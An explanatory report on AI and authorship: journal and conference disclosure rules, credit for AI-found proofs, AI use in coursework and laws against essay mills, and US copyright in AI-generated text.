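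## What do scientific journals and mathematicians accept?

Scientists build on published results that they haven't checked. A doctor who changes a treatment because of a trial can't rerun the trial, and a mathematician who uses a theorem may never have worked through its proof. Both rely on the people named on the paper to have done the work properly and to answer for any mistakes. Universities and funders use the same names to decide whom to hire and what to pay for. Journals therefore have rules about who may be an author, and those rules have never depended much on who chose the words.

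### What medical journals require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many medical journals follow. Under them, an author must meet four conditions:

1. They made a substantial contribution to the design of the study, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the paper or critically revised its intellectual content.
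3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for the whole work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

These conditions combine the contribution and accountability criteria. Critical revision is enough to meet the second condition, so Professor Smith could be an author without writing a word. The scientist who gave an AI agent a topic and approved its paper would have trouble meeting the first condition, even if they were willing to answer for the result.

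ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* rules out AI systems as authors because they can't take responsibility. It recommends that journals require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce the work. Authors should explain in both the cover letter and the paper how they used it. They should also review and edit any AI output, and be able to assert that none of it is plagiarised. Journals may treat a failure to disclose as misconduct in some circumstances.

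In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, under which authors, reviewers and editors should disclose which AI tool they used and for what purpose. Editors and reviewers also shouldn't upload a manuscript to an AI system that might not keep it confidential, unless the authors explicitly agree.

The medical journal JAMA has gone further, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). JAMA says authors must not use AI to generate references, and should not use it to generate opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments. Readers of a trial report mostly want to know whether the drug works, but an opinion piece is interesting partly because a particular doctor holds the opinion.

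### Help that authors needn't mention

ICMJE lists no exceptions to its rule that authors disclose their use of AI. Read literally, the rule means that a surgeon who has a chatbot correct the commas in a paper should describe this in both the cover letter and the paper.

Oxford University Press (OUP) updated its guidelines in September 2026 and expects book and article authors to be open about "any significant use" of AI (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). Trivial help is presumably exempt, but OUP doesn't say in its announcement whether polishing a paragraph is trivial.

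The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have set a clearer rule for their 2027 meeting. Authors must disclose substantive use of AI, but not minor copy-editing or improvements to the grammar or clarity of their own text. An edit meant to improve clarity can still change a claim, and the authors would be responsible for the changed claim whether or not they had to disclose the edit.

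### What authors actually disclose

In an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers worldwide, 74% were unclear about which uses of AI they should disclose. Most supported disclosure, and 44% worried that disclosing would make others think less of their work. Only 36% kept records of their AI use during research, so many of the rest would have to write a disclosure from memory. One respondent, unsure what the rules required, admitted to usually hiding any trace of AI.

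Few medical authors disclose using AI. Two research letters found that between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors submitting to JAMA Network and BMJ journals did so, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). In the JAMA journals, 68% of the declared uses were for correcting or refining language.

Actual use is almost certainly much higher. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated from changes in word frequencies that 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained AI-influenced wording by the end of 2025. His figure covers different journals from the two letters, and probably later months, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. He also estimated that authors used AI for 68% of paragraphs in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. Authors interpret their results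 in the discussion, so changing the wording there can easily change what they claim.

Astronomers seem to behave similarly. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a blog post by a journal editor, describes a study, also based on vocabulary, which concluded that more than half of recent astronomy papers had AI help and that only a tiny fraction of those declared it. In the editor's experience, authors who do declare their use of AI understate it.

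The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, written for the research group Epoch AI. That month, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians may have been using AI more, admitting it more, or both.

The mathematician Hendrik De Bie looked at every new preprint in two branches of mathematics during one week in September, 152 papers in all. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, sorted them by what they disclosed:

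| Statement in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No statement about AI | 55.9% |
| AI helped with the mathematics | 34.9% |
| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 5.3% |
| The authors used no AI | 3.9% |

A reader can't tell whether the authors in the top row used no AI or just didn't mention it. For all 152 papers, De Bie emailed the authors and asked them to add or improve a statement. He had received 33 replies when he wrote up the results. Several authors promised to add a statement, and some refused to name the model they had used. Springer has told the editors of a journal De Bie serves that it will make AI statements compulsory for new submissions by the end of the year.

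### Whether journals should require disclosure

The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC), by contrast, has dropped its disclosure requirement. The American College of Cardiology's *State of the Art Review Discusses Risk and Potential of AI* (2024) cited JACC's policy as an example of the disclosure rules that journals needed. JACC's editor-in-chief, Harlan Krumholz, explained in a 2026 editorial why the journal doesn't require disclosure. Authors remain responsible for everything they publish and should still describe in the methods section any AI they used to conduct the research.

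Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, summarises the editorial, agrees with it, and adds several arguments. He first argues that a disclosure doesn't make a paper more accurate. People misread data and cite the wrong papers too, so editors and reviewers have to check the evidence whatever the authors say about AI.

JMIR Publications, which publishes digital health journals, takes the other side. In *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, Leung (2026) argues that reviewers can use their limited time better if they know what AI did, where, and who verified the results. For instance, a reviewer who learns that AI screened the literature can look for missing studies. This is a good reply to Turner, but it works only for precise disclosures. A reviewer can't tell what to check from "We used ChatGPT in preparing this manuscript", and Leung also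 considers vague statements far less useful.

Turner also thinks that journals can't enforce disclosure. Authors who follow the rule have to explain themselves, while dishonest ones leave the box unticked. A detector can't establish whether someone got an argument from an AI and then wrote every sentence themselves. Leung compares AI disclosure to declarations of funding and conflicts of interest, which journals also mostly take on trust. Such declarations are still useful because an author who makes a false one can't later claim that nobody asked. The comparison is imperfect because a drug company usually has a record of its payments, whereas an author can delete a chat.

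So many submissions to the opinion-paper track at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, appeared to break the track's rules on AI that NeurIPS (2026) called author declarations "insufficient" and began auditing where the text had come from. These audits demand far more of authors than ticking a box does.

Disclosure may also bias reviewers. Turner expects reviewers to become suspicious of a paper when they learn that AI helped, and to suspect that authors who deny using AI are lying. Schilke and Reimann's experiments support the first worry, since people trusted a writer less after disclosure even when it was mandatory. De Bie would have every paper carry a statement, even if its authors used no AI, so that having one no longer singles anyone out. That should help somewhat, but reviewers could still mark down every paper that reports AI use. A journal could hide the statements until reviewers had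 judged the paper, but then reviewers couldn't use the information as Leung intends.

Finally, Turner argues that these rules will age badly. A paper from the 1990s that disclosed its use of a spell-checker would look silly now. Most people would let authors fix a typo without declaring it, and most would want to know if AI wrote the whole discussion section, but they disagree about the cases in between, such as shortening a sentence, tightening an argument or reordering paragraphs. This is a strong objection to a yes-or-no question, which nearly everyone will soon answer the same way, but a much weaker one to a statement of what the AI did. De Bie wants mathematicians to name the model, the theorem or section it helped with, and whether it was used for exploring, proving or reviewing. He warns that even "proofreading" is ambiguous, because it can mean checking a proof or checking its grammar.

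*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed disclosure of AI use. It opens with a two-sentence disclosure of its own, in which Kretschmer states that he wrote all the text himself and used GPT-5.6 Sol to find historical examples, legal precedents, and words he could define but not recall, and to help with the bibliography.

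Krumholz and Leung both want the methods section to report AI that helped conduct the research, so the two sides disagree only about help with writing. Readers benefit from knowing that AI suggested the main argument of a discussion section, but hardly at all from knowing that it fixed the commas. An exemption like STOC's therefore seems better than no requirement or ICMJE's rule, which is so broad that few authors follow it.

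### Who signs a proof that AI found

Most of these rules assume that people did the research and AI helped, but in mathematics the AI sometimes does the research. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the famous Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author.

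*Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the long-running theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, argues that if OpenAI formally publishes the paper, it should list everyone who worked on the model, as the paper that verified the Higgs boson did for its contributors. That paper's author line has only "ATLAS Collaboration", but nearly three thousand names follow at the end. The post argues that OpenAI should also name someone to handle legal questions.

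OpenAI released ten more results at the start of August. A model generated the mathematical arguments and translated each proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both what the system did and what human intellectual work is. The company accepts responsibility for the proofs being correct.

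Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post criticising OpenAI's statement, mentions several mathematicians who go further and think an AI system should sometimes count as the author of a valid proof it has found.

Many others reject both ideas. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed, holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Its drafters say mathematical results are attributable to specific people, who take credit for them and answer for their correctness. They also object that models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the work they draw on, so crediting a machine can hide much human labour.

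Naming a model as the author would be the clearest way to show readers where the argument came from, but the hardest to reconcile with existing rules. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose position most publishers follow, points out that an AI tool can't take responsibility, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. A company can do all three, which is an advantage of OpenAI's approach. But readers can't tell from a company's name which people checked the proof and could explain it.

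OpenAI's approach still breaks the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher. Under those rules, which Silicon Reckoner quotes, an author must be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the content. The ACM also doesn't allow collective authorship. The post concludes that OpenAI will have to name human authors to publish any of the ten results in an ACM journal. If the model really generated the whole argument, though, it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI made the required intellectual contribution, so a correct and important proof could have no eligible author.

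One reader of the post argues that whoever takes credit for a paper's strengths should take the blame for its faults. Another replies that AI could be a co-author without any responsibility, since the human authors already answer for the whole paper. OpenAI offers to take the blame without the credit, which one of the Declaration's drafters called "very clever and extremely political". The offer itself seems reasonable, since a parent whose child breaks a plate in a gift shop also pays for it without claiming to have broken it. But a company that sells AI models benefits when people believe that its model did the work alone.

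The Declaration says that credit must go to humans, but its guidance on which ones has a gap. It asks authors to search for the earlier work behind an AI's result and cite it, and to say so in the paper when they can't trace it. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman objects that mathematicians cite the proofs they use directly but not the proofs behind those. As AI-generated proofs accumulate, he argues, new papers will cite them instead of the human work they rest on. He doesn't think any of the Declaration's recommendations would prevent this.

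Disputes about human credit have already started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covers OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been doing closely related work with an Anthropic researcher, and he publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned of a promising direction from them. Naming a company or a model on the paper would not help settle that question.

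Some researchers list only themselves as authors and credit the AI in the text. Scientific American describes two papers, submitted on the same day, that prove the same result in quantum cryptography. One was by a graduate student and the other by two professors, and both credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with finding the core ideas. Readers know whom to ask about the proof and where its main idea came from. This seems the most informative of the current arrangements, although a hiring committee that sees only a list of publications will miss the acknowledgement.

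Computational Complexity recommends roughly the same once a model is publicly available. The post treats a released model as a tool, so a researcher who uses it should disclose its role but needn't add the company as a co-author, even if one prompt was enough to get the proof. The one-prompt case is hard to accept if the author's name is supposed to be evidence of mathematical ability, because the person who typed the prompt may not understand the proof.

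### Why STOC asks for a video

STOC's organisers designed their 2027 rules to address researchers who submit results they don't understand. *Explaining the New Policies* observes that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Besides selecting good papers, the conference exists so that researchers can meet and learn from one another. A talk is little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions about the result, even if a computer has checked the proof.

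STOC requires each submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one listed author, visible on screen, explains the result, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. Its *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides and edit the recording, but a person has to give the talk. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, and it can't make up for a gap in the written proof, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

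The other rules also make authors answer for their work. All authors must be human, reviewers can see their names, and the conference posts every submission publicly. Nobody may submit more than five papers. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the STOC list has 1,665.

The video tests whether an author can explain a paper, which is part of the accountability criterion, but not who found the proof. Someone who got a proof from an AI and studied it for a month could give an excellent talk, and STOC wouldn't object, since it allows authors to use AI. An author who found every step alone but speaks poorly in public could do worse. The test is also easier than a conversation, because reviewers can't interrupt a recording and an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Only one author has to appear, so the video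 provides no evidence about the others.

Even so, the video gives reviewers better evidence of understanding than a signed statement does. It is much harder to talk about a proof for half an hour without understanding it than to tick a box accepting full responsibility for it.

### More papers with a single author

Computational Complexity describes a thought experiment in which you and a student write a paper by email, contributing equally. You then discover that the student was mostly pasting your messages into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. The student should come off the author list, but publishing the paper as yours alone would feel strange, since you did only half the work.

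More researchers may now be in roughly this position. The share of papers with a single author had fallen for decades as science became more collaborative. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) examined whether this changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Matsui used OpenAlex, a database of more than 300 million works, including 126 million that he classed as peer-reviewed, and divided them into 26 fields.

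For each field, Matsui fitted one straight line to the share of solo papers before 2022 and another from 2022 onwards, and compared their slopes. If the share had been falling by 1 percentage point a year and then fell by only 0.2, the change in slope would be +0.8, even though solo papers were still becoming rarer. The change was positive in 23 of the 26 fields, and solo papers became more common in 11. In mathematics, computer science and psychology, the change was about +1.7 points a year. In chemistry and physics it was close to zero.

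Matsui suggests that AI can replace a co-author who writes, codes or runs statistics, but not one who operates laboratory equipment. This fits the arts and humanities less well, because their share of solo-authored papers kept falling even though much of their work is writing. He points out that working alone was already normal there, which left little room for a rebound. Another possible reason is lower AI use. In OUP's survey, 35% of arts and humanities researchers said they never use AI for research, compared with 15% in science, technology and medicine.

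A wave of newcomers who prefer to work alone could have produced the same trend, so Matsui also followed individual authors. Before 2022, the chance that an active author would publish a solo paper in a given year had been falling by about 0.9 points a year. That decline stopped or reversed, even after he adjusted for authors' field, seniority, citations and productivity. It also stopped or reversed among people with no solo paper in their previous 14 active years, many of whom had never published alone. Engineering had the largest change of any field, but individual engineers were hardly more likely to publish alone than before.

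The content of the papers also fits the idea that AI replaced co-authors. Researchers who published alone after 2022 stayed about as close to their earlier joint work as those who kept collaborating, but covered a 23% narrower range of topics. Solo papers shifted slightly towards computational work.

This is good evidence that a long trend changed, but weaker evidence that AI changed it. Matsui couldn't observe who used AI, and he acknowledges that the end of pandemic-era publishing may have contributed. Most peer-reviewed papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT existed. In journals and conferences that the database covered continuously, the decline in solo papers slowed sharply but didn't reverse. Some of the new solo papers may also come from paper mills, which sell fake or worthless research.

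If Matsui is right about the cause, a single name on a paper no longer shows that one person did all the work. His own paper has one author, but he discloses that he used two Claude models to help develop and debug the analysis code and to revise the manuscript's clarity, structure and English. A few years ago, a junior colleague might have done some of that work and become a co-author. Matsui worries about those colleagues, because many of them learned to write and analyse data by doing it for senior researchers.

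## When does AI help with schoolwork become cheating?

Matsui worries about junior researchers who learn to write by drafting papers for senior colleagues. Students are a more extreme case, because nobody needs what they write. Their teacher assigns essays so that they practise building an argument and show how well each of them can do it. An AI-written essay serves neither purpose, even though it could be better than anything the class would produce.

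Coursework is the strictest case because students are supposed to do the work themselves. A scientist can often leave the drafting to someone else and make up for it by checking every claim and taking responsibility for the result. A student who hands in an AI's essay has still skipped the work, even if they understand the essay fully and stand behind every word.

Having AI write an essay can deprive a student of practice or give others a false idea of the student's ability, and either problem can occur without the other. A student who has AI write an unmarked practice essay learns little, but nobody is misled about their ability. When a student who already writes well has AI write a marked essay, they miss little practice, but the mark no longer reflects what they can do. Rules against cheating deal mainly with work that misrepresents a student's ability.

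### The same help under different rules

In August 2026, a committee at MIT (2026) recommended that every course choose an AI policy from a common menu and explain how it fits what the course teaches. Under the four options in the draft menu, students may use AI for anything, may use it only as a support, must use it, or may not use it at all. The first option suits a course that grades students mainly on AI-free work in class. A student in that course could have AI write the whole congestion-charge essay without breaking a rule, while a student in another course could be disciplined for asking it for an outline.

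The committee expects the support-only option to suit many MIT courses. This option treats AI roughly like a classmate or teaching assistant. Students may use it for brainstorming, editing and explanations, but not to produce "full or substantial assignment solutions", and they must cite any material or ideas from it.

Proofreading is clearly fine under this option. Idea generation is fine within limits, which the student who took all six points from an assistant probably exceeded, even with a citation. Paraphrase is the hardest to place because the option permits editing but lets teachers prohibit submitting AI-generated text as one's own, and a student who has AI reword a whole essay is doing both. The committee found that teachers and students disagree about whether an AI-written outline counts as support, and it asks teachers with strong views to name the uses they allow.

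Other universities set different limits. Birmingham bans AI-written text in theses, Canterbury would let AI polish a whole chapter if the student reviews and acknowledges the changes, and Stirling allows AI drafting on some assignments. Many syllabuses at Brown University did not set clear expectations about AI, and a committee circulated sample statements in August 2026.

Students have to work out from the assignment which kinds of help are allowed. They can't rely on a kind of help's general reputation or on what another teacher allowed last term.

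How confused students are is less certain. MIT's committee describes them as confused and concerned about a lack of clarity, consistency and justification. But in an autumn 2025 survey by MIT's student newspaper, 75% of undergraduates thought teachers' expectations about AI were clear, and in a campus survey the following spring, 72% agreed that MIT had given them adequate guidance. Students who come to a listening session about AI may be more worried than most. Students may also know each teacher's rule and still not understand why the rules differ.

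### What MIT wants teachers to change

The committee concluded that AI can already give reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", including essays, proofs and coding problems. It reports no test of this judgement, but few people who have used a current model on such assignments would find it surprising.

Many MIT teachers have responded to AI by giving exams more weight, but the committee warns against relying on this. Exams reward speed, and if they count for most of the grade, students have less reason to put effort into long, difficult projects. The committee prefers oral exams, portfolios built up over a semester, and work done at home that the student then discusses in class. A teacher could ask the author of the congestion-charge essay why night workers should be exempt but not carers. This resembles STOC's video, except that the teacher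 can interrupt. Questioning students this way also takes far more staff time, and the committee raises the possibility of limiting class sizes.

The committee lists a total ban among its options but admits that policing AI use outside class is "essentially impossible". A ban therefore depends heavily on students accepting the reason for it. The committee advises teachers to explain what a student would fail to learn by using AI, instead of simply calling it cheating.

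MIT's disciplinary system also needs work. It treats what a student hands in as either their own or someone else's, but a student who asked AI to tighten a paragraph hasn't copied anyone in the usual sense. Staff told the committee they were unsure which AI cases to refer.

The committee strongly recommends that teachers disclose when they present material that AI substantially generated, or use AI for grading or feedback. Students had complained of a double standard when teachers used AI in these ways but restricted it for the class. The complaint is stronger for feedback than for slides, because students usually assume that a teacher who comments on their essay has read it, whereas teachers aren't graded on how well they make slides. Following its own advice, the committee states that AI generated none of the report's text, but that members used ChatGPT to find repetition in early drafts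 and a coding tool for some of the graphs.

### Explanations and finished answers

Nearly all students now use AI for their studies, but this alone is little evidence of cheating. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 94% had used AI to help with assessed work. The table shows what some of them had used it for and how many considered each use acceptable.

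| Use of AI for assessed work | Had done it | Found it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring their thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text that they then edited | 25% | 23% |
| Putting AI-generated text directly into the work | 12% | 15% |

Five times as many students had asked for explanations as had pasted AI text straight into their work. But the share who had pasted AI text rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in this survey. The figures for generated text can't be added together, because one student may be counted in more than one of them.

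The survey asked whether students had *ever* used AI in these ways, so a student who once pasted in a single AI-written sentence counts the same as one who pastes AI text into every essay. Some students probably didn't admit to pasting, and others had permission. The first row also covers quite different requests. Asking AI to "explain what a congestion charge is" helps a student begin an essay, while asking it to "explain how you would answer question 3" may complete the essay for them.

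MIT's student newspaper found a similar ranking of uses among 659 undergraduates. More than 80% used language models to explain course material, and more than half used them for "coursework completion", which could include checking answers as well as generating them.

### When help improves learning

Experiments can help show whether a request for AI help harms learning, which is a separate question from whether it breaks a rule. In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024), 459 upper secondary school students wrote an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them. They then rewrote their essays themselves, some using feedback from GPT-3.5 and the others without feedback.

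Essays in the feedback group improved by about 0.19 standard deviations more, according to an automated scoring system, and those students also felt more motivated. The effect is small, and the comparison group got no feedback, so the AI may have been worse than a teacher. The experiment measured the revised essay, so it can't show whether the students would write a better one next time without help.

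*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey without AI after they had practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version, or neither. The tutoring version avoided giving the answer and offered hints that teachers had helped design.

During practice, the plain chatbot raised grades by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, apparently because many had asked it for answers. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so its hints prevented most of the harm but produced no clear gain.

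This is good evidence that improved homework can hide the fact that students are learning less. It is weaker evidence about essays, because a mathematics problem usually has one answer that a student can ask AI for, while a student who gets an essay draft from AI may still learn something by reworking it. Several AI companies now offer study modes that are also designed to give hints before answers.

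The results also suggest that a student can follow the rules and still do badly. If a course allows unrestricted AI use, a student who has AI do every assignment hasn't cheated, but may get a lower exam mark than they expected.

### Students who need the help

AI help makes some students' essays better evidence of what they can do. A student with dyslexia may have an excellent argument about congestion charges that a marker struggles to follow because of the spelling. If the course tests argument and not spelling, correcting the spelling helps the marker judge what the course is meant to test. A student working in a second language is in a similar position, and AI offers them help that others get from a parent or a paid proofreader.

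How much help is fair depends on what the assignment is meant to assess. An economics teacher might reasonably accept an essay that a student wrote in Mandarin and had AI translate into English, but an English composition teacher would learn nothing from it about the student's English.

MIT's committee lists accessibility among AI's benefits but gives little advice on how course policies should provide for it. Some of its recommendations could create new obstacles. An oral exam may be hard for a student who stammers, and writing early drafts by hand in class may be hard for one whose disability affects their handwriting. The committee also warns that detectors may mistake the writing of neurodivergent students and non-native speakers for AI text, so these students can be wrongly accused of using AI even when they follow a ban.

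A university can approve particular AI help for a particular student, who then breaks no rule by using it. But many students have no diagnosis, or don't want to discuss theirs with every teacher, so a course that doesn't test spelling or grammar would do better to let all students use AI to correct their spelling and grammar.

### Laws against selling essays

A student commits contract cheating by submitting work for credit after a third party, usually for payment, gave help that the rules didn't permit. Businesses that sell this help are called essay mills. According to the law article *AI providers as criminal essay mills*, they typically claim to offer general educational support, and legislators have often written broad laws to catch them.

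In England, the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* makes it an offence for a business to complete all or part of an assignment for a student, if the result "could not reasonably be considered to have been completed personally by the student". A business also commits the offence if it gives the student material they could use in the assignment, and that material was prepared for the assignment or isn't generally published. The penalty is a fine. Students don't commit the offence merely by using the service, though their university can still punish them.

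Under the Act, a student who has help still completes the work "personally" if the assignment permits that help. Selling a student a draft could therefore be lawful on one course and a crime on another, depending on each course's rules.

Australia's law on academic cheating services, in force since 2020, covers work that is, or could reasonably be regarded as, a "substantial part" of a task students must do personally. The first draft of the bill covered "any part of a piece of work". Universities Australia, which represents the country's universities, pressed for the change because the draft could have made it an offence for a parent to proofread an essay. According to IPEd's *Deterring academic cheating services*, commercial providers risk up to two years in prison, while unpaid helpers risk only fines.

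The Federal Court of Australia imposed the first penalty under the Australian law in *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc* (2026). Chegg, an American company, ran a subscription service in which human experts answered students' questions. It admitted three breaches involving students at Monash University. One student uploaded screenshots of a database exam on the day of the exam and handed in what an expert sent back. Another submitted an engineering assignment that repeated an expert's errors. The court ordered Chegg to pay A$500,000 in penalties and A$150,000 in costs.

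Chegg had told its experts not to answer exam questions, made students accept an honour code, and reminded them of it each time they asked a question. These measures did not prevent the breaches, and Chegg still had to pay.

### Could the laws reach an AI company?

Suppose a student in England pastes an assignment into a chatbot, gets an essay and hands it in, although the course bans AI. The wording of the Act seems to fit the company behind the chatbot well. The company acts in the course of business, its chatbot generated the material for the assignment, and nobody had published that material before. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* argues that the Act probably covers free chatbots too, since their makers have commercial reasons for offering them.

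The company's best defence would be to prove that it did not know, and could not with reasonable diligence have known, one of three things: that the student might use the material in an assignment, that they had to complete it personally, or that the course didn't permit the help. A request for "an essay on congestion charges" might come from a student or a city official, but ignorance is harder to prove if the request includes the mark scheme and a deadline. A standard term in which users promise not to cheat isn't enough on its own.

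Some AI services would have more trouble claiming they never suspected their users were students, because they advertise essays to students. In 2023, *AI providers as criminal essay mills* examined several such services, including one that promised to write an essay in 24 hours and others that offered to get AI text past detectors.

In Australia, an AI company's liability for writing a student's essay may depend largely on what "work" means. In the Chegg case, Justice Lenehan held that it means the intellectual labour of the person providing the service, not the product of that labour. An AI company could argue that no person did any intellectual labour on an essay its software generated. But the judge chose this meaning partly because he thought that focusing narrowly on the product would defeat the purpose of the law. Parliament wanted to stop people from graduating in fields such as engineering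 and medicine without the skills their degrees imply, and an AI-written assignment creates that danger just as a human-written one does. He also found that Chegg would have lost under either meaning. In a case against an AI company, a court could reasonably rule either way.

No court or regulator appears to have decided whether either law covers a general-purpose chatbot. Colbran, Beer and Cowling suggested early in 2023 that asking ChatGPT to write an assignment could count as contract cheating in Australia. Australia's regulator, TEQSA, has blocked essay-mill websites and observed that tools such as ChatGPT may be changing how the mills operate. It later told a parliamentary inquiry that education law would have to become "more agile", according to Future Campus' *TEQSA tackles AI*. England has no equivalent regulator bringing these cases, so they would fall to the police and the Crown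 Prosecution Service, which have more urgent crimes to deal with.

### Agents that do the coursework

A student using an AI agent in their browser doesn't even need to copy and paste. Once the student has logged in to the course website, the agent can open the assignment, read the instructions, write an answer, fill in the quiz and press "submit". The website may record all of this as the student's own activity.

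In October 2025, someone posted a video of Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent, completing a Coursera course. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of Perplexity, which makes Comet, replied, "Absolutely don't do this." A public reprimand doesn't prevent other students from doing the same, and Instructure, the company behind Canvas, a course website that many universities use, told The Verge that year that it could not completely block such agents.

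Universities can change what they ask for instead. MIT's committee suggests having students write on platforms that save each version, since an essay that should take hours is suspicious if it appears within minutes. This works against a student who pastes in a finished text, but an AI agent could presumably type slowly and make revisions. It is harder for a student to have an agent take their place in a conversation about the work afterwards. The committee recommends that MIT provide access to agents because they are becoming part of professional work. It also worries about fairness, since students who can afford $200 a month may get tools that complete a substantial course project overnight.

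Agents may also weaken an AI company's legal defence of ignorance. A chatbot gets only what the student pastes in, but an agent that has logged in can read the course title, the deadline and the rule on AI. The company would then find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known, even with reasonable diligence, that the student had to do the work personally.

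## What do copyright law, book publishing and journalism require?

Laws against essay mills depend on who did the work, because a degree is supposed to show what its holder can do. Copyright law also depends on who did the work, but it uses this to determine who owns a text and can stop others from copying it.

### Who owns AI-written words in the United States

American copyright covers only what a human created. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that AI output can have copyright only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (summarised in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). In a text, those elements are the particular words and their arrangement. Anyone may use the ideas behind them.

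Writing a prompt isn't enough to claim copyright in the output. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) quotes the Office's explanation that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas". Someone who asks for a sad poem about a night bus has supplied an idea, and the model determines the words. The Office illustrated this with a prompt for a photograph of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, which the prompt hadn't specified, and added a human hand that nobody had asked for.

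Revising the prompt many times doesn't give the user copyright in the output either, according to Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI Generated Materials and US Copyright Law*. The US Copyright Office compares this to rolling the dice again. The columnist who asked an AI for sixty arguments and had it write up the best one would therefore own little or no copyright in the column.

A person can still own part of a text that AI helped to produce. A poet who asks a model to write a new ending for their poem keeps the copyright in the original lines that remain. An editor who picks thirty AI-written poems and puts them in a creative order can own the selection and the order, but not the poems. A writer who creatively revises an AI draft can own the revisions. The Copyright Office decides case by case how much human contribution is enough.

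Part of the Copyright Office's reasoning may not last. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, from an American law firm, reports that the Office found prompts don't give enough control, partly because models don't consistently follow instructions. Models have followed them much better since early 2025. But even a model that follows instructions perfectly has to supply nearly all the words when the prompt is one line long, and a prompt detailed enough to fix every word would already contain the text.

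### What the courts have decided

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged the human-authorship rule by naming his AI system as the sole author of an image. In 2023, a federal court in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register the image. An appeals court agreed in 2025, holding that copyright requires a human author in the first instance, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. Thaler had told the Office that the system made the image on its own, so the judges didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute to count as an author.

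*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that issue. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts, by his count, into the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. When the Copyright Office refused to register the picture, he sued, comparing his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera. In January 2026 the Office asked the court to uphold the refusal, arguing that Midjourney had created the expression Allen was claiming. Law360's case page listed no ruling as of June 2026.

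The comparison with a camera partly holds. Photographers don't place every leaf in a picture, and American courts have treated photographs as works of authorship since the 1880s. But a photographer usually sees the scene before pressing the shutter, while Allen didn't see each picture until Midjourney had made it.

In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man was the author of a picture of a young woman he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He had sued a blogger who used the picture to illustrate a poem. The court found that his choice of prompts and settings, and the adjustments he made after seeing the first results, expressed his own taste and judgement. It ordered the blogger to apologise and pay 500 yuan. One trial court's decision about one image doesn't settle Chinese law on AI-written text, but by the court's reasoning, the kind of repeated prompting that the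 US Copyright Office dismisses would count towards authorship.

### Owning a text and being honest about it

Copyright gives odd results as a test of honesty. The student who got all six points about bus lanes from an assistant and wrote 100 new words owns the copyright in the whole paragraph, because they chose every word. Another student thought of everything themselves and had AI paraphrase their paragraph until none of the original words were left. They own the copyright in their original paragraph, but probably not in the AI's wording, which they handed in. A teacher testing argument would rank the second student higher.

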